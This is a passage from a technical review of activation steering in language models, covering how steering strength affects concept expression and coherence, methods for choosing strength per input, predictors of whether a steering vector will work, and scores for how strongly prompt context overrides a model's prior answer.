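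The S-curve for concepts has weaker support. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". The curves were less regular for lying than for joy, and steering in early layers often broke the pattern. At some strengths, punctuation became the most probable output and the concept disappeared from the text.

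Concept presence for "evil" rose early, dipped and rose again, because the judge, Gemma, had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed most of the early rise.

### Why a trait can peak and then fade

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to imitating Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. On average, trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

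A trait can seem to weaken at high strengths even when the concept's probability only rises, because the two judges scored different things. The judge in the eleven-model study accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. GPT-4.1 judged the answer as a whole, using a separate rubric for each trait. A reply that repeats "happiness" fifty times contains the concept of joy but hardly expresses a joyful personality. The trait score can therefore fall because the text has become incoherent, even though the model's preference for the concept is as strong as before.

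Where the peak falls also depends on how well the researcher has estimated the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher strengths. A strength that is too high for one vector may therefore be too low for a better estimate of the same direction.

It is harder to tell which behaviours tolerate strong steering, because Bas and Novak's findings appear to conflict. They write that personas and style cues reach the highest trait scores and that personality traits peak lower, but they also report average scores of 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for personas. Public figures come last in both passages.

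### Preference and utility

To separate a change in preference from a breakdown of the text, a study needs a measure for each. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, built both from the probabilities of two prewritten answers to the same question. For a restaurant review, one answer might be positive and the other negative. If the model gives them the probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

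$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}.$$

Preference is the propensity applied to whole answers. Utility is meant to measure whether the model still produces a suitable answer of either kind. Suppose steering raises the probability of the positive answer from 2% to 3% and lowers that of the negative answer from 6% to 0.1%. Preference rises from −1.1 to 3.4, while utility falls from −2.4 to −3.4. Most of the rise in preference comes from the negative answer becoming less probable.

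This definition of utility is narrow, since a good review with different wording counts as a failure. Utility can therefore fall either because the model uses different wording or because its output has become incoherent.

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides before levelling off. They found similar curves when they scaled changes to the model's weights instead of adding a vector, so the pattern isn't specific to steering vectors.

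Their explanation is that the hidden states of ordinary text occupy a limited region of the space, and that later layers can't process states far outside it. In the report's notation, they model preference as

$$\left(s\alpha + u\right)D(\alpha) + k, \qquad D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-q}.$$

The factor $D$ represents how well the later layers can still use the hidden state. It is 1 at $\alpha_0$, where the steered state is closest to the normal region, and falls as $\alpha$ moves away from $\alpha_0$. $L$ and $q$ set how soon and how steeply it falls. All three constants, $\alpha_0$, $L$ and $q$, take separate values for positive and negative strengths. Utility has the same form without the term $s\alpha$, so steering can change it only through $D$.

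With $s = 0.5$, $L = 100$, $q = 1$ and $\alpha_0 = u = k = 0$, preference is 0.96 at a strength of 2, 2.5 at 10 and 1.5 at 30. It peaks where the loss in $D$ begins to outweigh the extra push. With $q = 0.5$ it would level off instead, so the same model can produce both a plateau and an inverted U.

The formula explained over 95% of the variance in most settings, and 83% at worst. This is weaker support than it seems, because the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and could fit many smooth curves with a bend. The formula also uses steering strength, not a measured distance from the normal region, so the fit shows that the response bends in a regular way but not that leaving this region causes the bend.

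Xu and colleagues also trained steering vectors to raise preference while keeping both prewritten answers probable. On AxBench, a collection of steering tasks, they combined scores for the concept, instruction following and fluency into one score from 0 to 2. In Gemma, their trained vector scored 1.65, compared with 1.06 for the difference of means and 1.56 for the best rival training method. But when they changed Gemma's weights instead of adding a vector, the rival method scored slightly higher.

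### Angle and length

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied the two changes separately in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, describing direction by the cosine between the hidden state and the steering vector.

The same push turns a short state further than a long one. If both start perpendicular to the steering vector, a push of length 10 brings a state of length 20 to a cosine of 0.45 and a state of length 40 to only 0.24. To reach the same cosine for every token, the strength has to vary. For a state that starts perpendicular, the geometry gives:

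| Target cosine | Length of the push | Length of the state after adding it | Share of the other content left if the length stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 71% |

The two lengths are multiples of the original state's length. The last column applies to spherical steering, which rotates the state toward the concept without changing its length, so everything perpendicular to the concept shrinks. Advocates of spherical steering had argued that a hidden state's direction encodes concepts and that keeping its length protects the text.

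Aparin and Gaintseva tested both claims on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The concepts do lie mainly in the direction of the hidden states. Probes trained on states rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the original states, and probes trained only on the length performed near chance.

The results supported the claim about length less well. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the rotated states by 20% reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, so a lower value means better predictions. The largest increase the researchers tested was 20%, and at this cosine it always gave the lowest perplexity, so the best length may be greater.

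They suggest that a longer state leaves more room for information other than the concept. Another possibility is that later layers read a normalised copy of the state, so their additions don't grow with its length and make up a smaller share of the final sum. If those layers respond badly to a strongly rotated state, their errors would then affect the output less.

When the researchers added the same vector to every token, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference. Neither explanation easily accounts for this, because the comparison also keeps the direction fixed and changes only the length. The benefit of extra length may therefore depend on forcing every token to the same cosine.

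The same value of $\alpha$ therefore rotates each token's activation by a different amount, and a susceptibility per unit of $\alpha$ averages over these rotations. Reporting the cosine reached and the change in the activation's length would make strengths easier to compare between models.

### Basins of hidden states

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that, inside the model, the response along a steering direction can have distinct steps, whereas the accounts so far treat the response to steering as a smooth curve. They rotated a hidden state in a full circle through the steering direction while keeping its length fixed. They then ran each point of the circle through several layers and measured how fast the result moved as the angle changed.

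The researchers use the term "basin" for a region where the result hardly moves. Within a basin, the layers draw neighbouring states together and partly undo a push. Between two basins, a small rotation changes the result a lot. Steering would work by carrying the state over the boundary into the next basin.

In Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into separate basins. As the researchers rotated English states toward Chinese, the most probable next token switched from English to Chinese when the state entered the Chinese basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found a similar pair of basins for complying with a request and refusing it.

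One experiment pushed only the first token's hidden state into the refusal basin. The model then refused a harmless request, and the hidden states of later tokens fell into the same basin without further steering. Steering toward refusal usually applies a weaker push at every token position instead.

The study also compared real hidden states with artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance. At the layers where the difference was clearest, the change in length from one layer to the next distinguished real states from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997. Later layers can therefore process a steered state differently even when it fits the mean and covariance of normal states, so these two statistics don't fully define a normal region.

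### Choosing the strength for each input

The response curves suggest a simple way to choose one strength for all inputs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that makes the concept most prominent while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a fixed limit.

But the best strength depends on the prompt. In the three-token example, steering at a strength of 1 brings the probabilities to 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. A prompt that starts with those probabilities needs one unit less to reach any later row of the table. A strength that suits a neutral prompt can therefore be too high for one that already leans strongly toward the concept.

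Adaptive rules are designed to correct for this using the hidden state. In one rule, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA; Hedström et al., 2025), a probe predicts the model's error. MERA steers only when the predicted error exceeds a threshold, and it steers more strongly when the predicted error is larger.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, instead use the largest strength that keeps the hidden state among those of the target class. Their method first reduces the hidden states to their main directions of variation. It then measures the distance from the mean $\mu$ of the class by

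$$d(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the class, so a step counts for less in a direction where the class varies widely. The limit is the distance that contains 95% of the examples. Along a line, $d(x)^2$ is a quadratic function of $\alpha$, so the largest allowed strength is the larger root of a quadratic equation.

In one dimension, suppose this region runs from 6 to 14 and the steering vector has length 5. A state at 3 gets a strength of (14 − 3)/5 = 2.2, a state at 9 gets 1.0, and a state at 16 gets −0.4, which moves it back to 14. If the line misses the region, the rule uses the strength that brings the state closest to the region. The method steers only in layers where the vector separates the two classes well.

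On seven datasets and six models, the rule had an average steering score of 0.38, where higher is better. MERA scored 0.32, a fixed strength of 1.5 scored 0.20, and a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.15. The advantage varied widely, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the rule scored −0.49 with Qwen 2.5 7B, while the fixed strength of 1.5 scored 0.04. Vogels and colleagues didn't include a fixed strength tuned for each model in this comparison, so part of the gain may come from a better average strength rather than from adapting the strength to each input. Their test for normal states also relies on a mean and a covariance, and Finlayson and colleagues made artificial states that match both but don't behave like real ones.

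Finlayson and colleagues compared their own rule with a tuned strength. For each token, the rule finds the deepest point of the next basin in the steering direction and chooses the strength that moves the state there. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already in Chinese, the rule applies no steering. They call the method parameter-free, although it has a maximum strength and uses the tuned strength in under 0.5% of cases.

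They steered 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text toward Chinese. They had tuned the fixed strength on separate Wikipedia text. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The remaining predictions were neutral tokens, such as punctuation.

| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other text: Chinese | Other text: not Chinese |
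|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adapted to each token by basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from tuning a single number. Adapting the strength to each token raises the share of Chinese tokens by another 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 points on other text. The last row comes from a search over strengths that used the output, so it shows how much an ideal rule could gain. The basin rule achieves only about a tenth of that remaining gain on Wikipedia and about two fifths on other text, so its main advantage may be that it holds up better on text unlike the tuning data. The experiment counts scripts one token at a time, so it doesn't show whether the resulting Chinese would make sense.

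## Can hidden states predict whether steering will work?

No rule for choosing a steering strength can help if the vector has no useful effect on a behaviour, or if it pushes the response to a particular prompt the wrong way. Researchers usually find this out by steering many outputs at many strengths and having a judge read them. Because this is slow, several groups have looked for signs in the hidden states that predict whether a vector will work.

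### What the slope averages over

The usual measure of success is the steerability slope, which Tan and colleagues introduced. Their seven strengths $\alpha_k$, spaced evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, add up to zero, so the least-squares slope simplifies to

$$s = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\,\bar m(\alpha_k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_k \alpha_k\,\bar m(\alpha_k),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average propensity. A negative slope means that the vector does the opposite of what the researcher intended.

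Because the formula is linear, the slope of the average equals the average of the inputs' slopes. Suppose six of ten inputs have a slope of 2 and four have a slope of −1. The average is 0.8, the same as for ten inputs with a slope of 0.8 each, but in the first case steering has the opposite of the intended effect on four inputs.

Real datasets often look like the first case. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) counted the inputs whose propensity fell when they added the vector. Vectors built from each of several prompt types raised the average propensity, but 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. In the six least steerable datasets, the share was around half, which is what a vector with no consistent effect would produce. This count treats small and large shifts in the wrong direction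 the same, so it doesn't show how much harm steering does.

The slope is also a poor guide to the effect of strong steering. A vector whose effect levels off at 2 units of log-odds can have the same slope near zero steering strength as one that could reach 10. Pinto objects that a slope over such a narrow range can't distinguish a change in the largest attainable effect from a change in the strength needed to reach it. The distinction matters when researchers compare contexts. Tan and colleagues measured steerability again after adding instructions that name the trait, and the old and new slopes correlated at 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B. But such instructions also change the bias, and the slope stays the same if they only shift a straight part of the response curve sideways.

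### Agreement among the training examples

A difference-of-means vector $v$ averages the differences $d_i$ between paired training examples. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tests whether steering works better when these differences point the same way. It measures directional agreement by the average cosine between each difference and the vector:

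$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i^{\top}v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The thesis tests steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of questions about behaviour and personality, each with 250 training pairs. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. In the six least steerable datasets, the differences scattered widely and some were perpendicular to the steering vector.

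Part of the link with the size of the effect may come from the vector's length. If all differences have the same length $r$, the formula reduces to $A = \lVert v\rVert/r$, because the average of $d_i^{\top}v$ is $\lVert v\rVert^2$. Take two differences of length 5:

| Differences | Their average, $v$ | Agreement | Length of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) and (4, −3) | (4, 0) | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8) | (1.4, 0) | 0.28 | 1.4 |

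Differences that point in different directions partly cancel out and leave a shorter steering vector, so the same multiplier changes the hidden states less. Braun didn't rescale the vectors to a common length. He also found that the individual differences were longer in the more steerable datasets, which makes the steering vectors for those datasets even longer.

This objection applies less to the share of inputs that move the wrong way, because in the linear range a longer vector makes each input's shift larger without changing its sign. The correlation between agreement and this share is therefore better evidence that agreement itself matters.

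Braun's thesis also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, which differed in whether they included a filled-in answer, an instruction or five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to work well on the same datasets. This suggests that the difficulty of steering depends more on the behaviour, or on the questions that represent it, than on the exact vector.

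### Separation between the two groups

Braun also found that steering works better when the positive and negative examples overlap less along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested a similar idea on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 26 datasets on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They built each vector from half of a dataset and measured the slope on the other half, layer by layer. Their main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

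$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})},$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+})$ is the average squared distance of the positive examples from their own mean, and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})$ is the same for the negative examples. If the group means are 5 apart and each group has a spread of 10, the ratio is 25/20 = 1.25.

Across all models, datasets and layers, this ratio correlated with the slope at 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance in the slope. But some datasets and layers might be easier to steer for other reasons. To control for the dataset, the researchers subtracted each dataset's average ratio and average slope from its values, then correlated what was left. This tests whether, within one dataset, steering works better at layers with clearer separation. They controlled for the layer in the same way, which tests whether,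 at one layer, steering works better on datasets with clearer separation.

| Correlation with the slope | Signal-to-noise ratio | Same, by rank | Directional agreement | Same, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model separately | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Controlling for dataset | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Controlling for layer | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

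The paper calls the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor, but directional agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six models. Both measures are worse at identifying the best layer for a given dataset, where the rank correlation is 0.56, than at identifying the most steerable dataset at a given layer, where it is higher. Bhattarai and Alhanai treat each combination of dataset and layer as a separate observation, but neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the observations provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

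Vector length is again a problem because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers added $\alpha v$ without rescaling $v$. Doubling the length of $v$ doubles the slope in the linear range and, if the spread stays the same, quadruples the signal-to-noise ratio. The slope and the ratio would therefore correlate even if every direction had the same effect per unit of length.

The vector's length may account for much of the correlation in the four Qwen and Gemma models, but not in the two Llama models, according to a comparison in the appendix. On the persona datasets, the squared length alone correlated with the slope at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, not far below the 0.58 to 0.81 for the full ratio. In the Llama models, the squared length correlated at only −0.03 and 0.12, while the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. Dividing each slope by the vector's length would be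 a more direct test, but a vector of the same length rotates hidden states less at layers where they are longer. Comparing vectors at equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would avoid both problems.

### Does clear separation mean the right direction?

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the signal-to-noise ratio predicts steering because it reflects how well the vector recovers the model's true direction for the behaviour. The true direction in a real model is unknown, so they built artificial hidden states. Each was a sum of one target direction and 20 to 120 background directions with random weights. The target direction's weight was slightly higher on average in the positive group. Over 6,000 runs, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. Its correlation with the number of active background directions was −0.33, and it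 was unrelated to how much the directions overlapped.

The 0.91 follows almost entirely from the design. Let $g$ be the true gap between the groups, $T$ the spread of each group and $n$ the number of examples per group. If the background weights are independent in the two groups, random error adds about $2T/n$ to the squared length of $v$. Then

$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{g^2}{2T} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \cos^2 \approx \frac{g^2}{g^2 + 2T/n} = 1 - \frac{1}{n\,\mathrm{SNR}}.$$

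With $n$ fixed at 400, as in the experiment, a higher ratio always means a higher expected cosine. A ratio of 0.005 gives a cosine of about 0.71, and a ratio of 0.05 gives 0.97.

In the artificial test, error comes only from chance, since the background directions are equally common in both groups. Chance error often seems small in real data. For most of Braun's datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Systematic error, such as the mixing of formality and politeness in an unbalanced dataset, is more worrying, because a mixed vector can separate the groups clearly and more examples won't correct it. The artificial test doesn't include systematic error. It also involves no steering, so it can't show that a better direction makes steering work.

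### Predicting a single output

Directional agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio each give one number for a whole dataset at a given layer. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome of each steering attempt. They built ASTEER, a collection of 1.42 million steered outputs from Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each pairing of 150 concepts with 50 prompts, they steered each model with difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and with vectors from probe weights at 18 strengths.

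GPT-5-nano labeled each output under-steered if it answered the prompt without the concept, successful if it answered with the concept, and over-steered if it no longer answered coherently. Three people checked 600 outputs, and their agreement with these labels was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Fan and colleagues left out combinations of prompt and concept that already succeeded without steering, so that a model's existing bias wouldn't count as a success of the vector. Averaged over all strengths, 11% to 23% of the remaining attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures also depend on which strengths the researchers included. Concepts about form, such as emojis or capital letters, succeeded least often, at 7% to 15%. Some of them, such as "exactly 3 bullet points", may be impossible to produce with a constant push.

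In Qwen and Gemma, the probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times larger than the difference-of-means vectors for a comparable effect. The probe vectors needed strengths over 20 times smaller in Llama than in the other two models. The researchers didn't rescale the vectors to a common length, so these gaps don't show that a model is 20 times less susceptible to one kind of vector.

Their predictor, SteerBoost, works as follows:

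1. Steer the model and let it generate the first few tokens.
2. Run the prompt and the same tokens through the model again without steering.
3. Compare the steered and unsteered hidden states at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, in seven layers from the steered layer to 15 layers above it. The comparison records how far the state has moved, whether the change still points along the steering vector, and how both develop from token to token.
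4. Combine these measurements with the vector's length and the steering strength, and predict one of the three labels.

The last step uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Fan and colleagues trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and held out the other 30. They report macro-F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that label that are right with the share of its true cases that are found. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.33.

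The last two columns show how well the vector's length and the strength predict the outcome without any hidden states.

| Vector and model | Seen concepts | Unseen concepts | Seen, length and strength only | Unseen, length and strength only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, Qwen | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means, Gemma | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means, Llama | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
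| Probe, Qwen | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Probe, Gemma | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Probe, Llama | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

On unseen concepts, the hidden states improve the score by 0.08 to 0.17. On seen concepts in Llama, they add almost nothing to the score or make it slightly worse, so a large part of the overall score comes from knowing the steering strength.

SteerBoost is best at recognising failure. It identified 87% to 93% of the over-steered outputs but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as under-steered. For difference-of-means vectors, over 75% of the information the trees used came from the first two tokens. The direction in which steering had moved the hidden state was more informative than the distance.

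These predictions can shorten the search for a good strength. The researchers ranked all 45 strengths by predicted chance of success, then generated full outputs in that order until the judge accepted one. With up to 20 attempts per prompt, this found a successful strength about 98% as often as trying all 45, while generating about 11% as many tokens. SteerBoost can therefore rule out many poor strengths, but it still needs a judge to identify a good one.

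### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that hidden states reveal the overall trend of steering but not the outcome for a single input. The ideal push for an input is the difference between its current hidden state and a state that leads to a fluent answer with the target concept. They treat this difference as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector built from many inputs rarely points exactly along this axis, so it usually has a perpendicular component.

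In their account, the part along the axis moves the output toward the concept. The perpendicular part can help or hinder, depending on whether it mostly strengthens the target concept or others. They call its direction around the axis the "phase", and they call the directions that help "sensitive sectors".

They then argue that a researcher can't infer the sensitive sectors from the axis. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures can produce the same vector. For example, if three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the difference (3, 4) could be 3 units of the first concept and 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third alone. The same perpendicular push could help steering in one case and hinder it in the other.

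This argument rules out predictions based only on the axis and the steering vector, but not those that use the hidden state itself or the later layers' response. Gao and colleagues even assume an idealised space in which each point determines the output, so two inputs with the same hidden state, steered in the same way, must give the same output however the state is divided into concepts.

Their most direct test used 100 concepts. For each test question, they recorded the strength at which the target concept first appeared. They then checked whether pairs of questions with similar axes also had similar strengths. In Gemma 2B, the correlation was −0.034, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test shows that the similarity of two axes is a poor predictor, but it didn't include a predictor trained on hidden states.

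The evidence for the cylinder itself is weaker. In one experiment, the researchers gradually removed the perpendicular part of each vector. It then took higher strengths to make the concept appear and to make the text break down. But they didn't restore the vector's original length, so weaker steering could explain both effects. In another experiment, they searched for vectors that made a target answer more probable and mapped the loss, which measures how improbable that answer remained. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis but by only 0.51 around it. With random directions these figures fell to 1.59 and 0.07, so the pattern isn't just an artifact of the procedure. Still, the phase, which is supposed to make single outcomes unpredictable, had a much smaller average effect than movement along the axis.

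### How far the results conflict

Results conflict on whether separation between positive and negative examples predicts steering. Gao and colleagues cite Bas and Novak, who found that it doesn't always predict success, but Braun found that it did, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. Gao and colleagues argue that separation reflects only the part of the push along the axis, and that directional agreement is the better measure because it shows how consistently the vector follows that axis. But in Bhattarai and Alhanai's data the two measures perform about equally well. The conflict could also come from differences in method. Bas and Novak had a judge score free text, while the other two studies compared the logits of fixed answers and used vectors of unequal length.

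On single outputs, the conflict is smaller than it seems. SteerBoost scores about 0.7 on unseen concepts, while Gao and colleagues call individual outcomes unpredictable. But SteerBoost uses the steering strength and the first steered tokens, and Gao and colleagues' comparison of axes includes neither. Part of SteerBoost's score also comes from predicting that very strong steering ruins the text, a trend the cylindrical hypothesis predicts too.

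Comparing the two claims directly would require fixing the concept, vector and strength, then predicting on which prompts steering succeeds. Fan and colleagues' scores pool results across concepts, vectors and strengths, so they don't measure how well SteerBoost makes that prediction. Their search found a working strength more often than a rule that reused each concept's best strength from the training prompts, but the search could try up to 20 strengths per prompt and the rule only one.

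## How strongly does context override a model's prior answer?

Outside research, the influence on a model's answer usually comes from text in the prompt, such as a retrieved document, a user's claim or a set of worked examples. If a prompt contains the claim that the capital of France is London, followed by a question about the capital, the model can answer London or give its prior answer, the one it would have given without the claim. As with steering, the result depends on how strongly the model favored one answer beforehand and how much the added text shifts that preference. Some measures of context's influence do not separate these two factors.

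### Scores for contexts and entities

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define one score for the context and one for the entity in the question, such as a person or a country. Let $q$ be a question about an entity and $c$ a context placed in front of it. The persuasion score of the context is

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)},$$

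where the sum runs over possible answers $a$. This is the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with this context and a baseline. The susceptibility score of the entity is the average persuasion score over contexts,

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q) = H(A \mid q) - H(A \mid C, q).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the score is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. Both scores are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

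Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the researcher uses two contexts equally often, one claiming A and the other claiming B:

| Entity | Probability of A after "A" | Probability of A after "B" | Baseline | Persuasion scores | Susceptibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 85% | 90% | 0.017 and 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Unfamiliar | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.368 and 0.368 | 0.368 |

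The paper defines the baseline $p(a \mid q)$ as the average over contexts, not the model's answer without any context. The susceptibility score therefore measures how much the answer depends on which context the model reads. If both contexts raised the probability of A from 10% to 90%, the baseline would also be 90% and the score would be zero, even though each context had reversed the prior answer.

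It also mixes bias with susceptibility in the log-odds sense. A context that raises the log-odds of an answer by 2 gets a persuasion score of 0.33 if the baseline is even odds, but only 0.05 if the baseline log-odds are −5. An entity can therefore have a low susceptibility score simply because the model starts with a strong bias.

### Tests on 122 relations

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital of" and "official language of", from the YAGO knowledge graph. For each relation, they collected 50 real entities and 50 fake ones made up by GPT-4. They also wrote 600 contexts per relation, split evenly among plain statements, assertive ones ("Definitely, the capital of…") and negations. Each relation had two open questions and two yes-or-no questions. They tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using next-token probabilities in place of whole answers.

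Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were more persuasive than contexts about other entities. This held for 95% to 100% of the open questions and 83% to 100% of the yes-or-no questions, depending on the model. Assertive wording made contexts more persuasive mainly on yes-or-no questions, where a word like "definitely" may simply make "yes" more likely. Negations often differed from plain statements in persuasiveness, but not in a consistent direction.

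The researchers expected models to be less susceptible to context when asked about entities they knew from training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility scores than fake ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. The score had a rank correlation of only −0.23 with how often an entity and its answer occur near each other in the training data. The highest scores fell as this frequency rose, but rare entities had both high and low scores.

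These results fit the idea that familiarity makes a model's prior answer harder to override. They don't show that a context shifts the log-odds less for familiar entities, because a stronger initial preference for one answer would also lower the score. Also, only 6 of the 600 contexts mention any given entity, so its susceptibility score is mostly an average over contexts that don't mention it.

Another weakness of the persuasion score is that KL divergence measures how much a context changes the model's probabilities, but not whether they move toward the answer the context claims. Du and colleagues compared contexts that made the model adopt their answer with contexts that left the original answer in place. The contexts that changed the answer scored significantly higher for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions.

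### Movement toward a chosen answer

The targeted persuasion score corrects this. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, let the researcher name a target distribution $\sigma$, usually one that puts all probability on a single answer, and calculate

$$\rho = W\big(p(\cdot \mid q), \sigma\big) - W\big(p(\cdot \mid c, q), \sigma\big).$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another, with each move weighted by a chosen measure of how far apart the two answers are. The first term is the distance to the target without the context, and the second is the distance with it. A positive score means the context brought the model closer to the target. The baseline is now the model's actual prior answer rather than an average over contexts.

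When the target is a single answer, all the probability must move to that answer, so there is only one way to rearrange it. The distance is then the average of how far each answer is from the target, weighted by probability. The simplest version counts every answer other than the target as 1 away, so the score is the rise in the target's probability. (The paper's formula for how far apart answers are has the two answers the wrong way round, but its description in words gives this result.) In the table above, starting from 50%, the contexts for A and B have the same persuasion score of 0.368, but their targeted scores for answer A are 0.4 and −0.4.

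Other versions of the score take account of how similar the answers are. For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues define the distance between two ratings as their difference divided by 9. Suppose a model gives a film a 3 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%, and after a good review it gives a 5 or a 7 with equal probability. For a target of 9, the average distance from the target falls from 0.58 to 0.33, and the score is 0.24. The simplest version would give 0, because the probability of a 9 hasn't changed. For word answers, the distance can be based on the angle between vectors that represent their meanings. The rating version assigns a distance of 0 to answers off the scale, so a context that stops the model from answering with a number also raises the score.

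The researchers tested the rating version on 1,000 films with artificial reviews. In one experiment, they put one negative review among nine positive ones and varied its position. In Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, the negative review had the most influence, as measured by the score, when it came first or last. The models' most probable ratings showed no such pattern.

One or a few negative reviews were also more persuasive than the same number of positive ones. But the negative reviews were for films that the model had rated above the midpoint, and the positive reviews were for films it had rated below. The initial ratings may have been further from their target in one group than in the other, which would have given them more room to move.

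The score needs a finite list of answers, and it still depends on the model's initial bias because it measures changes in probability. A comparison of how easily context changes different models' answers would have to use cases with similar initial biases or go back to log-odds.

### A direction for following the context

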